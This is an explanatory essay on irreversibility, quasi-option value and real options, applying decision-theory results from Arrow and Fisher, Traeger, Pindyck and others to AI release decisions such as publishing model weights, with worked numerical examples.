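# Irreversibility and Option Value as Reasons to Treat AI Decisions as Fundamental

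## What do "irreversible" and "fundamental" mean here?

In economics and decision theory, an irreversible decision is one that later choices cannot undo, or can undo only at a cost that is large relative to what is at stake. Decisions about AI vary widely in how reversible they are. A company may find out a month after releasing a model that the model helps people do something dangerous. If the company runs the model on its own computers and customers use it over the internet, it can switch the model off in an afternoon. If it has published the model's weights, the learned numbers that make the model work, it can do little, because it cannot call back the copies that strangers have downloaded.

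Economists have a theory of why this difference should count before anyone knows whether the model is dangerous. Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher published it in 1974, in work on the development of wilderness. Scholars of public administration separately distinguish fundamental decisions, which set the direction for many later ones, from incremental decisions, which make small changes and correct them as results come in. The question here draws on both ideas. When does irreversibility justify treating a choice about AI as fundamental, with a wide survey of alternatives and a deliberate commitment, and when does it favour small steps, prompt action or no special treatment?

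People use "irreversible" loosely, even in research that depends on the idea. *The concepts of irreversibility and reversibility in research on anthropogenic environmental changes* (Buhr, Lenzi and colleagues, 2025) reviews 91 scientific articles in which the idea played a substantive part and finds that 74.7% gave no definition. It also finds that researchers often use the word to warn as well as to describe, so calling a change irreversible partly implies that somebody ought to prevent it.

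### Degrees of irreversibility

A reversal cost is what it takes, in money, time and harm already done, to return to roughly the earlier situation. Few decisions have a zero or infinite reversal cost. *Quasi-option value*, a chapter in a cost-benefit analysis manual from the OECD, an association of mostly rich countries, gives the example of a primary forest cleared for farming. Foresters can grow a secondary forest there that may look much like the old one, but its ecology will differ. The hosted AI model is not perfectly reversible either, because switching it off does not take back the advice it gave or rescue the small businesses that built their products on it. The two companies' reversal costs therefore differ in degree, though the difference is very large.

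Reversing a change can also be harder than making it. Ecologists use the term hysteresis for a system that crosses a threshold and does not recover when the pressure on it returns to the old level, but needs a much bigger push in the other direction. An office that replaces its translators with software can face a similar problem. It can cancel the subscription in a minute, but that does not bring the translators back, and some of them will have left the trade by then.

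Whether a change counts as irreversible depends on how long we allow for its reversal, which is a matter of choice. Buhr and colleagues reprint two definitions from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the UN's climate science body. In its fifth report, a change is irreversible if natural recovery takes substantially longer than the change itself took. In its sixth, recovery has to take substantially longer than "the time scale of interest". Taken literally and applied outside climate science, the older definition would make a broken leg irreversible, since the break takes a second and the healing takes months. The newer one avoids this problem but doesn't specify whose interest sets the time scale. Two influential studies of climate tipping points used a "political" horizon of under 100 years and an "ethical" one of 1,000 or 10,000. For most AI decisions, the relevant period is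 the far shorter time between noticing a harm and the harm becoming large, so a remedy that takes two years is of little use if the damage will be complete in six months.

Whether a decision is reversible also depends on who would have to reverse it. A health ministry that regrets moving its patient records to an AI supplier can pay to move them again. A village clinic that made the same move may have neither the money nor the staff to do so, which would make the decision final for the clinic. When a model's weights are published, anyone who downloaded a copy can easily delete it, but nobody can reverse the release.

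Arguments about irreversibility tend to conflate three obstacles to reversal. Some reversals are physically impossible, such as restoring a dead patient to life. Others are physically possible but too burdensome to be reasonable. A worldwide hunt for every copy of a set of weights, for example, would be ruinously expensive and intrusive. The third obstacle is verification, since nobody could confirm at the end of such a hunt that the last copy was gone. Sunstein (2018) allows for this kind of case in *Irreparability as Irreversibility*, where a loss may be irreparable because nothing can restore the earlier state, because the available remedies are not enough, or because outsiders can never know whether they are enough.

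The remaining obstacle is unwillingness. A parliament can repeal most laws by a simple vote but often will not, because the people who gain from the law defend it. Buhr and colleagues cite ecologists who say that reversibility often depends on costs and public support, and they add that "irreversible" may conceal a judgement that the effects are too costly to reverse. That is a good reason to treat unwillingness separately from the other two obstacles. A scandal or an election can end unwillingness in a week, whereas technical progress can bring down a prohibitive cost over years. Calling a law irreversible because its repeal is unpopular also excuses the people who could repeal it. Still, someone deciding today has to forecast what later governments and companies will do, because an affordable reversal offers little protection if nobody will carry it out. That forecast needs evidence beyond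 a measure of reversal cost.

### The objection that everything is irreversible

In a sense every act is irreversible, because time runs one way. The American legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2008) gives everyday examples in *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm*. If Jones plays tennis this afternoon instead of working, he can't get the afternoon back. A couple who holiday in Greece in July can never spend that July elsewhere. If a government delays an oil project in Alaska for five years, the oil won't be available when it otherwise would have been. Whether an act counts as irreversible depends on how one describes it, and under a narrow enough description every act does. If the concept covers an afternoon of tennis as well as the extinction of a species, it can't help anyone choose between policies.

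One could reserve "irreversible" for changes that are both permanent and grave. Sunstein finds this sensible, since losing a wisdom tooth is permanent but calls for no special policy, but he thinks the definition adds little. If permanence matters only because it makes a harm worse, a rule about irreversible harm is just a rule about serious harm.

The better reply is that a decision is irreversible, in the sense that matters, when it removes later choices that somebody might have good reason to want. Jones can still work tomorrow. Waiting five years to drill in Alaska has a cost, but the oil is still in the ground and people can still choose whether to drill. Clear-cutting an old redwood forest, however, prevents everyone who comes later from choosing to preserve it, and some of them may know much more about what the forest was worth. Sunstein traces this idea to environmental economics,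 where it supports paying a premium to keep such choices available while information is missing.

The sense of "irreversible" used here is still evaluative. People who disagree about which later choices are valuable will disagree about which decisions are irreversible, and no definition can settle that. In *The Concept of Irreversibility*, the philosopher Neil Manson (2007) distinguishes thermodynamic, medical and economic senses of the word and asks whether each is purely descriptive or also evaluative.

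Sunstein's other conception of irreversibility comes from environmental ethics. An extinct species is unique, and people do not value it on the same scale as money. We can use option value to decide when to wait before risking such a loss, but not to weigh the loss against a gain in hospital efficiency.

Investment theory uses "irreversible" more narrowly, to describe sunk costs, which are money that the spender cannot get back. Advertising is a standard example, and office equipment is a partial one, since it resells for much less than it cost. A bank deposit, by contrast, is reversible. This usage is compatible with the broader one, but it shows that precautions can be irreversible too, which talk of irreversible harm tends to hide. If a power station installs a filter to meet a new rule, the cost of the filter is as sunk as that of any other machine.

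### Incremental and fundamental decisions

"Irreversible" describes a decision's consequences, while "fundamental" and "incremental" describe its place among other decisions and how people make it.

In *The science of "muddling" through*, the political scientist Charles Lindblom (1959) described two ways an administrator could set policy on inflation. The "root" method, possible in principle, is to list every relevant value, from full employment to the protection of small savings, work out how much of each is worth how much of the others, and compare all possible policies, from abolishing markets to abolishing all public controls. The "branch" method is to try to keep prices level, bear one or two other goals in mind, and ignore the rest for now. The branch method leaves out important possible outcomes, alternative policies and affected values, according to the University of Utah's teaching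 notes *Muddling Through*, but an official has time to carry it out. In Lindblom's account, practitioners expect to get only part of what they want each time, and to repeat the process as conditions change and predictions improve. An incremental decision is a small change from present policy, made with limited analysis and corrected as results come in.

In 1967 the sociologist Amitai Etzioni proposed a compromise between the two methods, which he called "mixed scanning". *Mixed Scanning Model of Decision Making in Organizations* (Etzioni, 2016) describes a hierarchy in which fundamental decisions sit above incremental ones that work them out or prepare for them. "Scanning" means searching for information, evaluating it and drawing conclusions, and the scheme includes rules for how much effort each level should get as the situation changes. A fundamental decision requires a broad look at the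 main alternatives, rather than the exhaustive list that Lindblom thought impossible, and it can leave the details to the smaller decisions that follow.

The textbook chapter *Theories of Decision-Making* notes that such theories can be read as descriptions of how officials behave or as advice on how they should. Here they serve as advice. Treating a decision as fundamental means examining more alternatives, taking more time, involving a higher or wider authority, and making an explicit commitment at the end. Suppose an AI company is considering publishing a model's weights. Under an incremental approach, a product team would schedule this like any other release. If the company treats the decision as fundamental, it goes to the board and perhaps to outside reviewers, who also consider publishing a weaker model, giving vetted researchers access, or holding the weights for a year. They then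 record the reasons for their choice and the conditions under which they would reconsider it. This process takes too much time and money to use for every decision.

American law already contains a rule roughly like this. The National Environmental Policy Act requires federal agencies to discuss "any irreversible and irretrievable commitments of resources" in a proposed action. Sunstein reports that courts have insisted that agencies prepare this analysis before they make those commitments. An agency may still go ahead with the action after completing the analysis.

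A decision can have one of these properties without the other. Having a wisdom tooth out is irreversible but not at all fundamental. A government that chooses to license AI developers instead of relying on lawsuits after the fact has made a fundamental decision, but a later government may be able to reverse it with moderate difficulty. So the definitions alone don't show that irreversible decisions should be treated as fundamental, and anyone who thinks they should be needs to give an argument.

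### Expected value, discounting and net present value

The economic argument starts from the ordinary method of weighing costs and benefits, which is to calculate net present value (NPV). NPV is the expected benefits minus the expected costs, after discounting. An expected value is the average of the possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability. Discounting reduces later amounts to what they are worth today, so at a rate of 5% a year, 105 next year counts as 100 now.

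In a hypothetical case, a hospital can spend $100,000 on an AI system for reading scans that has no resale value. Over the next year, the system will save the hospital either $180,000, with a probability of 60%, or $40,000, with a probability of 40%. After that, it will be obsolete.

- Expected saving: 0.6 × 180 + 0.4 × 40 = 124
- Discounted at 5%: 124 ÷ 1.05 = 118.1
- NPV: 118.1 − 100 = 18.1

The NPV is positive, so under the usual rule the hospital should buy. That rule compares buying now with never buying. According to the OECD, most cost-benefit studies make the same comparison, as though the decision had to be final today.

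The method accounts for permanence. At a discount rate of 5%, a loss of 10 a year that starts next year and continues for ever has a present value of 10 ÷ 0.05 = 200. At 2% the present value is 500, so the result depends heavily on the rate. Both values are finite, and an analyst who includes the permanent loss in this way has accounted for irreversibility as an amplifier of harm, but not for the lost chance to choose later with better information.

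Concern for that chance is different from risk aversion, though the two are easily confused. A risk-averse person prefers a certain result to a gamble with the same average result, or even a slightly higher one. If the scanner turns out badly, the hospital loses 61.9 in present value (40 ÷ 1.05 − 100), and a hospital that this loss would bankrupt might refuse the purchase despite the positive NPV. That would be a reasonable response to the spread of outcomes.

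The value of information is a separate quantity. Suppose a free and instant trial could reveal, before the hospital pays, which of the two outcomes it will get. The hospital would then buy only in the good case, where it gains 71.4 (180 ÷ 1.05 − 100). Its expected gain rises from 18.1 to 0.6 × 71.4 = 42.9, so the trial is worth 24.8. This calculation assumes that the hospital cares only about its average gain, not about risk. The trial has value only because a bad result would stop the hospital from buying the system.

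The OECD distinguishes option value from quasi-option value. Option value, the older concept in environmental economics, arises when people are risk-averse. Quasi-option value, which comes from Arrow and Fisher's work, also arises for risk-neutral decision-makers. A company therefore doesn't answer Arrow and Fisher's argument by saying it has a large appetite for risk.

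## Why is keeping an option open worth something?

A decision-maker who doesn't mind risk can still do better by delaying a step that looks worthwhile today. Economists reached this result while criticizing studies of pollution damage, which often treated probable damage as certain. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, showed that uncertainty about a project's environmental costs lowers its net benefits in certain important cases, so an efficient policy will generally restrict the activity to some extent.

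Arrow and Fisher considered a wilderness that nobody could restore after developing it. People would learn more over time about what it was worth, but they could act on that knowledge only if the wilderness was still there. As Graham-Tomasi (1993) describes the result in *Quasi-Option Value*, a decision-maker who takes the chance to learn into account places an extra value on preservation, compared with one who ignores that chance. Arrow and Fisher called this extra value quasi-option value (QOV). A practical worry motivated their theory, since government agencies seemed to be making decisions about natural resources as if nobody would ever learn anything more.

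Claude Henry, who spent the 1970s combining theory with detailed case studies of environmental decisions (Linnemer, 2026), published two papers on irreversible decisions in 1974. In *Investment decisions under uncertainty* (Henry, 1974), he considered a ring road around Paris that threatened public forests. He proved that a planner who replaces uncertain quantities with their averages will choose the irreversible act more often than is best, even if the planner is risk-neutral. In *Option Values in the Economics of Irreplaceable Assets* (Henry, 1974), he used the name "option value" for what Arrow and Fisher called quasi-option value.

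### A release decision in two periods

Suppose a company has built an AI system and is deciding whether to release it in a form it can't take back, for instance by publishing the weights. Releasing now brings an immediate gain of 10. The later effects depend on something nobody knows yet, such as whether the system will help defenders of computer networks more than attackers. These effects are worth +60 with probability 0.6 and −50 with probability 0.4. If the company waits one period, it gets 0 now and gives up the immediate gain for good, but it learns which case it is in before it decides again. The amounts include effects on other people as well as on the company, and they are all present values, so we can add them.

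Releasing now has an expected value of 10 + 0.6 × 60 − 0.4 × 50 = 26. Never releasing is worth 0, so the NPV is 26 and the ordinary rule favours release.

If the company holds back, it will release next period only in the good case. In the bad case it will do nothing and get 0. Holding back is therefore worth 0.6 × 60 + 0.4 × 0 = 36, which is 10 more than releasing now.

The company has given up a certain gain of 10 to avoid a 40% chance of losing 50, which is an expected loss of 20. This calculation uses only expected values, so it doesn't assume that the company dislikes risk.

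Waiting is also best at other odds. With the same payoffs, releasing now has a positive NPV whenever the probability of the good case is above about 36%, but it beats waiting only when that probability is above 80%. Between those two figures, a company that follows the ordinary rule releases too early.

### Deriving the rule

Traeger (2013), in *What's the Option?*, writes the model in a notation that separates the value of learning from the value of delay alone. Let x₁ and x₂ be the choices in the first and second periods, with 0 for holding back and 1 for going ahead. Irreversibility means that if x₁ = 1, then x₂ = 1. The payoff is u₁(x₁) in the first period and u₂(x₁, x₂, θ) in the second, where θ is whatever is uncertain at the start. The decision-maker learns θ between the periods. E means the expected value, and max means the best available choice.

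Traeger calculates the value of holding back in three ways, depending on how much the decision-maker takes into account.

- With learning: Vˡ(0) = u₁(0) + E[max u₂(0, x₂, θ)]
- With postponement but no learning: Vᵖ(0) = u₁(0) + max E[u₂(0, x₂, θ)]
- Now or never: Vⁿ(0) = u₁(0) + E[u₂(0, 0, θ)]

The formulas for Vˡ(0) and Vᵖ(0) differ only in the order of E and max. A decision-maker who learns θ can make the best choice in each case, so Vˡ(0) is the average of those best results. One who doesn't learn θ has to make the same choice in every case, so Vᵖ(0) is the best average that a single choice can give. In the release example, Vˡ(0) is the 36 already calculated. Vᵖ(0) is 16, because releasing next period without learning anything gives 0.6 × 60 − 0.4 × 50 = 16, while never releasing gives 0. Vⁿ(0) is 0.

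The value of going ahead now is V(1) = u₁(1) + E[u₂(1, 1, θ)], which is 26 in the example. It is the same in all three versions because, after an irreversible step, there is no later choice that information could improve.

The quantities in the rule are differences between these values:

- NPV = V(1) − Vⁿ(0)
- QOV = Vˡ(0) − Vᵖ(0)
- SOV = Vᵖ(0) − Vⁿ(0)

SOV, the simple option value, is the gain from still being able to act later even if nobody learns anything. Neither QOV nor SOV can be negative, because a decision-maker can always ignore new information and doesn't have to use an opportunity to act later.

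Acting now is better when V(1) is greater than Vˡ(0). If we subtract Vⁿ(0) from both sides, the left side becomes NPV and the right side becomes Vˡ(0) − Vⁿ(0), which is QOV plus SOV. So the rule is to act now only if NPV exceeds QOV plus SOV.

The release example gives these values, along with those for a variant in which the immediate gain is 25.

| | Immediate gain of 10 | Immediate gain of 25 |
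|---|---|---|
| Releasing now, V(1) | 26 | 41 |
| Holding back with learning, Vˡ(0) | 36 | 36 |
| Holding back without learning, Vᵖ(0) | 16 | 16 |
| Never releasing, Vⁿ(0) | 0 | 0 |
| NPV | 26 | 41 |
| QOV | 20 | 20 |
| SOV | 16 | 16 |
| QOV + SOV | 36 | 36 |
| Better choice | Hold back | Release now |

A company that compares NPV only with QOV, and leaves out SOV, can release too early. With an immediate gain of 10, the NPV of 26 is greater than the QOV of 20, so the company would release and lose 10 on average. As Traeger explains, a decision-maker who declines to act today doesn't lose the whole NPV, because the project may still go ahead later. The decision-maker loses only what the delay gives up. In the example, that is the immediate gain, so the company should release now only if that gain is more than 20. A gain of 10 is too small and a gain of 25 is large enough, though the information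 is worth the same in both cases.

Sometimes delay only postpones a project's costs and returns. In one of Traeger's examples, a project costs 1 and returns either 4 or 0 with equal chances, whether it starts now or one period later. The NPV of starting now is 1. If β is today's value of 1 unit received next period, SOV is β and QOV is β/2. Together they make waiting worth 1.5β, so waiting is better whenever 1.5β is more than 1, which holds at any discount rate below 50% per period. If a period were one year, that would be a very high rate, and the case for waiting would be strong. If it took ten years to learn the return, the threshold would be only about 4% a year.

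Investment theory has a related option value, due to Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck, that combines these quantities in a different way.

### Why averages favour the irreversible step

Analysts often replace an uncertain quantity with its average to make the calculation much easier. In the release example, an analyst would write 16 for the later effects and ignore the +60 and −50. The value of releasing now would still correctly come out at 26, but the value of holding back would come out at 16 instead of 36.

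The bias Henry identified always leads the analyst to undervalue holding back. The average outcome is accurate for someone who has committed and must live with whatever happens. But it undervalues the position of someone who can still respond, since that person will take the good case and turn down the bad one.

Fisher and Hanemann (1989) give a general proof in *Option Value*, using a formulation Michael Hanemann worked out a few years earlier. A planner decides what fraction of a tract of wild land to develop in each of two periods. Development is irreversible, and the planner knows the benefits of the first period but not those of the second. Benefits rise or fall in proportion to the amount of land developed, so the best choice is always to develop all of the land or none.

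Fisher and Hanemann then compare a planner who will learn the second-period benefits in time with one who won't. They use Jensen's inequality, which here means that the average of the best results is at least as high as the best of the average results. In the release example, the best results are 60 and 0, which average 36. Releasing averages 16 and not releasing averages 0, so the best average result is 16. Learning can therefore raise the value of leaving the land alone but can't raise the value of developing all of it now, so a planner who expects to learn will never develop more in the first period than one who doesn't.

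These conclusions assume an all-or-nothing choice. Hanemann (1989) notes in *Information and the concept of option value* that some of them need to be modified when the planner can choose any level of development and benefits aren't proportional to that level.

One way to correct the bias is to put an imaginary tax on the irreversible step. The analyst still uses averages but subtracts QOV, here 20, from the value of acting now. With an immediate gain of 10, releasing is then worth 26 − 20 = 6, less than the 16 from holding back. With a gain of 25, it is worth 41 − 20 = 21, more than 16. The tax leads to the right choice both times, but the analyst needs the full calculation to know that it should be 20.

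People may not need the mathematics to behave this way. Rauchs and Willinger (1996), in *Experimental Evidence on the Irreversibility Effect*, tested how people's choices changed when they could expect more information, and report that the results strongly supported Henry's prediction. This doesn't show whether public agencies do the same. Experimental subjects are told that information is coming, whereas an agency has to consider that possibility itself, and its standard appraisal form may have room for only one number.

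### Can quasi-option value be negative?

In 1984 the economist A. Myrick Freeman argued that it can, and questioned whether the prospect of learning strengthens the case for postponing irreversible development. Fisher and Hanemann (1985) replied in *Quasi-Option Value: Some Misconceptions Dispelled* that he had confused QOV with the net benefit of preservation.

Freeman's model has the same form as the release example. Development brings a known gain in the first period, followed by an effect that could be positive or negative. Suppose the immediate gain is 25. Holding back is worth 36 and releasing now is worth 41, so the net benefit of holding back is −5. Freeman identified this net benefit as QOV. In Arrow and Fisher's sense, however, QOV is the value of holding back with learning minus the value of holding back without it, or 36 − 16 = 20.

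The dispute is partly about words, since anyone who does the arithmetic correctly will release at a gain of 25, whatever they call the −5. But Freeman's reading hides a bias that exists even when it doesn't change the decision. At a gain of 25, a company that ignores learning would think holding back was worse than releasing by 25 (16 against 41), when it is worse by only 5. At a gain of 10, the company would think holding back was worse by 10, when it is better by 10. It undervalues holding back by 20 in both cases, but makes the wrong choice only at the lower gain. Fisher and Hanemann argue that ignoring learning always biases the decision against holding back when information arrives independently of that decision.

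The terminology is still not settled. The OECD chapter mentioned earlier defines QOV as the value of waiting minus the value of the better immediate commitment, either to go ahead or to rule the project out for good. On that definition, the release example has a QOV of 10 when the immediate gain is 10, and of −5 when it is 25. This works as a measure of whether to wait, but using it in Traeger's rule gives the wrong answer. This report always uses QOV in Traeger's sense.

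QOV also differs from the most a decision-maker should pay for information. In their 1989 paper, Fisher and Hanemann call it a conditional value of information, because it assumes that the decision-maker has held back. The unconditional value is the difference in worth between the best plan with learning and the best plan without it. When the immediate gain is 10, those plans are worth 36 and 26, so the company should pay at most 10 for a study that reports next period. When the gain is 25, the best plan is to release now with or without learning, so the study is worth nothing, although QOV is still 20. A safety team that cited the 20 to justify its research budget would overstate the value of the research.

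### Irreversibility is not a veto

Arrow and Fisher wrote in their 1974 paper that the irreversibility of an action "does not mean that it should not be undertaken", as Fisher and Hanemann point out. Irreversibility reduces the benefits of the action, which the decision-maker then weighs against the costs as usual. In the column for a gain of 25, releasing now is still right, even though the release is irreversible and goes badly four times in ten, and the truth would be known within one period.

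Fisher and Hanemann did agree with Freeman that QOV is, in his words, "a product of an appropriately structured decision analysis", meaning that the analyst can't estimate it separately and then add it to the analysis. The OECD similarly treats QOV as a measure of how much better a good decision procedure does than a poor one, rather than as a kind of value that people get from a forest, like timber or recreation.

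An analyst can easily count quasi-option value (QOV) twice. Suppose an analyst calculates that holding back a system is worth 36, which already includes the advantage of learning. A colleague then adds a QOV of 20 for flexibility and gets 56. Releasing now is right when the immediate gain is above 20, but the inflated figure raises that threshold to 40, so the company would hold back many systems that it ought to release. An analyst who has compared the options properly, including the option of waiting and then choosing, needs QOV only to explain the answer to somebody else.

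### How large can it be?

The theory doesn't determine how large QOV will be, and there are few estimates. Fisher and Hanemann's 1989 paper works through a partly hypothetical case. Researchers had found a wild relative of corn that grows back every year without replanting, in a remote mountain range in the Mexican state of Jalisco. Development planned for the area would have wiped the plant out. In *The Economic Theory of Nature Preservation*, Fisher and Krutilla (1983) had estimated that a successful hybrid could save American farmers around $4 billion a year, though they called the number highly conjectural.

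In Fisher and Hanemann's calculation, preserving the land has a 25% chance of bringing any future benefit and developing it has a 90% chance. The expected future benefits are $0.763 billion for preservation and $3.111 billion for development. The option value is still $0.328 billion, because the plant might turn out to be worth much more than the development. The planner should develop now only if the current benefits of doing so exceed those of preservation by more than $0.328 billion, whereas a planner who ignored learning would develop for any excess. These figures depend on assumed probability distributions, so we can learn little about Jalisco from them, but they show that QOV can be substantial even when the average case clearly favours going ahead.

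Studies of actual places give mixed results. The OECD describes a study of Costa Rican forests by Bulte and colleagues (2002), in which uncertainty justified more conservation but QOV mattered considerably less than ordinary questions of valuation, such as how to count benefits to the rest of the world. Corrigan and colleagues (2008) surveyed 158 people about water quality at Clear Lake in Iowa. They estimated that people would want compensation worth over 75% of their average willingness to pay if they had to commit to an improvement now instead of waiting a year to learn more. The two estimates aren't directly comparable, because the first comes from a model of forest use and the second from answers to hypothetical questions. Neither gives much reason to expect a standard mark-up for every irreversible decision.

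### What the result depends on

Waiting to learn is justified only when the step is irreversible, its effects are uncertain, and information will arrive in time to be used. If we remove any one of these conditions from the release example, with the immediate gain back at 10, the case for waiting disappears.

Suppose the company could withdraw the system next period at no cost and before any harm was done. It would release now, collect the 10, and withdraw if the news was bad. That plan is worth 10 + 0.6 × 60 = 46, compared with 36 for holding back. Learning is as useful as before, but the company no longer has to hold back to use what it learns. Traeger's rule also stops applying, because the value of acting now depends on whether the company learns.

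Most real cases fall somewhere in between. Suppose that in the bad case the company can pay to reverse the release instead of losing the full 50. If reversal costs 25, releasing now is worth 10 + 36 − 0.4 × 25 = 36, the same as waiting. The company should release now if the cost is lower and wait if it is higher. So a step that is moderately expensive to undo may not be irreversible enough for the argument to work. The reversal cost decides the answer in this example, although the OECD notes that some economists regard irreversibility as less important than uncertainty and learning.

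QOV is zero when the release is again irreversible but its later effects are certain. If everyone knows those effects will be +60, releasing now is worth 70 and releasing later is worth 60, so the company should release now. If everyone knows they will be −50, releasing now is worth −40, so the company should never release. The NPV alone gives the right answer in this case.

Some uncertainty doesn't make waiting worthwhile either. If the later effects might be +60 or +5, the company would release in both cases, so it gains nothing by finding out first. Graham-Tomasi finds the same in a more general model of resource use, where QOV is positive only if some of the possible news is good and some is bad. Similarly, a laboratory that would release its model whatever the safety tests found can't cite the value of those tests as a reason for delay.

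Finally, suppose the effects are uncertain but no information arrives. Holding back is then worth 16, the value of releasing next period on the same evidence, while releasing now is worth 26. A company that postpones a release "until we know more", with no research under way and no experience building up elsewhere, loses 10 and learns nothing. Waiting also provides no information if the company can learn only by releasing.

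Information can also be too weak to justify waiting. Suppose the company gets a test result next period that is right 80% of the time, whichever case is true. If it releases only after a favourable result, it will correctly release with probability 0.48 and wrongly release with probability 0.08, so waiting is worth 0.48 × 60 − 0.08 × 50 = 24.8, slightly less than the 26 from releasing now. The test has to be right about 82% of the time for waiting to be better. If it is right less than about 64% of the time, it has no value, because even after an unfavourable result the company would expect to gain by releasing.

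Information can also come too late to affect the decision. The OECD observes that politics may force an immediate decision, though postponement is often possible. If this is the company's only chance to release, holding back is worth 0 no matter how much it learns later, so the ordinary comparison between 26 and 0 is correct.

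## How do real options differ from quasi-option value?

A real option is the right, without the obligation, to take, delay, expand or abandon a project. Economists developed real options theory to explain business investment, separately from the work on wilderness, but they too found that a project with a positive NPV may be worth postponing. QOV is the value of learning to someone who has already held back, whereas the option value in investment theory is what a decision-maker gains from being free to wait, compared with having to choose now or never.

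### An investment that can wait is like a call option

A call option on a share is the right to buy the share at a fixed price, the exercise price, within a certain time. If the share rises above that price, the owner can buy it for less than its market price. Otherwise, the owner can let the option expire and lose only what it cost.

In *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Investment*, Pindyck (1990) compares a company that can make an irreversible investment now or later to someone who holds an option to buy a share. The cost of the investment corresponds to the exercise price, and the finished project corresponds to the share. In his example, a factory costs $800 and makes one widget a year forever. Widgets sell for $100 now, and next year the price will move permanently to $150 or $50, with equal chances. At an interest rate of 10%, building now has an NPV of $300. Waiting a year and building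 only if the price rises is worth $386, so the freedom to wait is worth $86. If the company builds now, it pays $800 and gives up an option worth $386, a total of $1,186, for a factory worth $1,100.

The comparison is useful because financial economists already knew how to value call options. If widgets trade on a market, the company can combine its option with a bet against the widget price, sized so that the package is worth the same next year whether the price rises or falls. Because the package is riskless, it has to earn the riskless interest rate, and the option's value can be calculated from that without estimating how much the company's owners dislike risk.

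Ben Bernanke had already drawn the comparison with a call option. To explain why business investment swings so sharply from year to year, Bernanke (1980) argued in *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Cyclical Investment* that companies hold back when they expect to learn something important soon. In *The Value of Waiting to Invest*, McDonald and Siegel (1982, published in a journal in 1986) derived a formula for when to stop waiting. Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck brought the theory to a wide audience in their 1994 book *Investment under Uncertainty*.

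### How far above its cost should a project's value be?

McDonald and Siegel begin with a government considering a canal through Everglades National Park. They argue that it should build only if the benefits exceed the costs by a certain margin, which they calculate for a simplified project. The project has an unrecoverable cost I, and the opportunity to invest never expires. The project's value V is known today but changes unpredictably, by random percentages whose average and spread stay constant.

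Suppose the company decides to invest the first time V reaches some threshold V*. That plan is worth

(V* − I) × (V/V*)^β

today. The first factor is the profit at the moment of investing. The second is the average discount for the time it takes V to climb that far, including the chance that it never does. A higher threshold raises the profit but lowers the discount factor. The plan is worth most when

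V* = I × β/(β − 1).

The number β is greater than 1 and depends on three quantities:

- r, the risk-free interest rate
- δ, the payout rate, which is what the finished project would earn in a year as a share of its value, and so what the company gives up by waiting
- σ, the volatility, which is the standard deviation of the yearly percentage changes in V

The formula is β = ½ − (r − δ)/σ² + √{[(r − δ)/σ² − ½]² + 2r/σ²}.

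With r and δ both at 4% and σ at 20%, β is 2, so the company should invest only when the project is worth twice its cost. If the project costs 100 and is worth 100 today, its NPV is zero, but the right to wait until it is worth 200 has a value of 100 × (½)² = 25. Waiting until it is worth 150 or 300 instead would give a value of about 22 in either case. At a volatility of 40%, β falls to about 1.37 and the company should wait until the project is worth about 3.7 times its cost.

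The best-known result in this literature is McDonald and Siegel's finding that it can be best to wait until benefits are double the costs. This result depends heavily on the payout rate, as these multiples show for an interest rate of 4%.

| Volatility | Payout rate of 4% | Payout rate of 20% |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.4 | 1.03 |
| 20% | 2.0 | 1.1 |
| 30% | 2.8 | 1.3 |
| 40% | 3.7 | 1.5 |

For a risk-neutral company, a payout rate of 20% means the opportunity's value is likely to shrink by about 16% a year while the company waits. Many AI products are probably closer to this than to a canal. McDonald and Siegel also consider an opportunity that may suddenly become worthless, for instance if a competitor releases a better product. A 10% yearly chance of this would lower the multiple from 2 to about 1.5. So a company can't apply "wait until it is worth double" to an AI project without considering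 how fast the opportunity is disappearing. If the payout rate were zero, waiting would cost nothing and the company would never invest, however large the NPV.

### Volatility and new technology

Volatility measures how much the project's value moves from year to year. At 20% volatility, the annual change in value will be within about 20 percentage points of its average in roughly two years out of three. In the release example, by contrast, the value is fixed, and the uncertainty is that the company doesn't yet know what it is.

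An analyst valuing an oil field can estimate volatility from past oil prices. Some parts of the AI industry also have market prices. *Speed-to-Power Dominates Energy Costs for AI Data Centers* (2026) values idle computing time at an observed rental price of $2.40 an hour for an H100, one of Nvidia's AI chips. With a long enough record of such prices, a company could estimate the volatility of its income from renting out chips.

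Nobody trades the total effects of publishing a model's weights, so they have no price history. The share price of the company that built the model is a poor substitute, because it reflects everything else the company does and leaves out most of the harm to other people. Pindyck acknowledges that the market-price method may fail for a new product unrelated to existing ones. An analyst can still solve the problem by choosing a discount rate, but Pindyck notes that no theory determines the correct rate without further assumptions about people's attitudes to risk.

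An analyst who can't tell whether volatility is 20% or 40% can't tell whether the threshold is 2 or 3.7 times the cost. For a decision about a new kind of AI system, the formula is therefore more useful for showing what matters than for producing numbers. The release example also relies on guesses, but it states its outcomes and probabilities explicitly, so people can debate them more easily than they can debate σ.

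### The bad news principle

Bernanke also found that someone deciding whether to wait can ignore how good the good news might be. His rule is to invest now only if delay would cost more than the expected loss from a mistake, which is the probability that the investment will turn out to be a mistake multiplied by the expected size of that mistake. In the release example, delay costs 10 and the expected loss is 20, so the company should wait.

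We can test this by changing the later effects, while keeping the immediate gain at 10 and the probabilities at 60% and 40%.

| Good case | Bad case | Release now | Hold back | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +60 | −50 | 26 | 36 | Hold back, by 10 |
| +600 | −50 | 350 | 360 | Hold back, by 10 |
| +6 | −50 | −6.4 | 3.6 | Hold back, by 10 |
| +60 | −20 | 38 | 36 | Release, by 2 |
| +60 | −100 | 6 | 36 | Hold back, by 30 |

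Changing the +60 makes both plans better or worse by the same amount, because the company releases the system in the good case either way. Changing the −50 matters only if the company has already released. This is the bad news principle, and it makes the size of the NPV a poor guide to timing. The company should wait with an NPV of 350 in the second row and release with an NPV of 38 in the fourth.

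In *More on Bernanke's "Bad News Principle"*, Maoz (2004) extends the principle to projects that earn a fluctuating profit over many periods. He finds that the level of profit at which a company should invest doesn't depend on how much higher profits might go, because a bigger upside makes investing now more valuable as well as the opportunity itself. This is why it is misleading to say, as McDonald and Siegel did, that volatility raises the threshold because the option's owner can take advantage of large favourable movements. It also means that a tax only on profits well above the threshold would make the project less valuable without changing when the company should invest.

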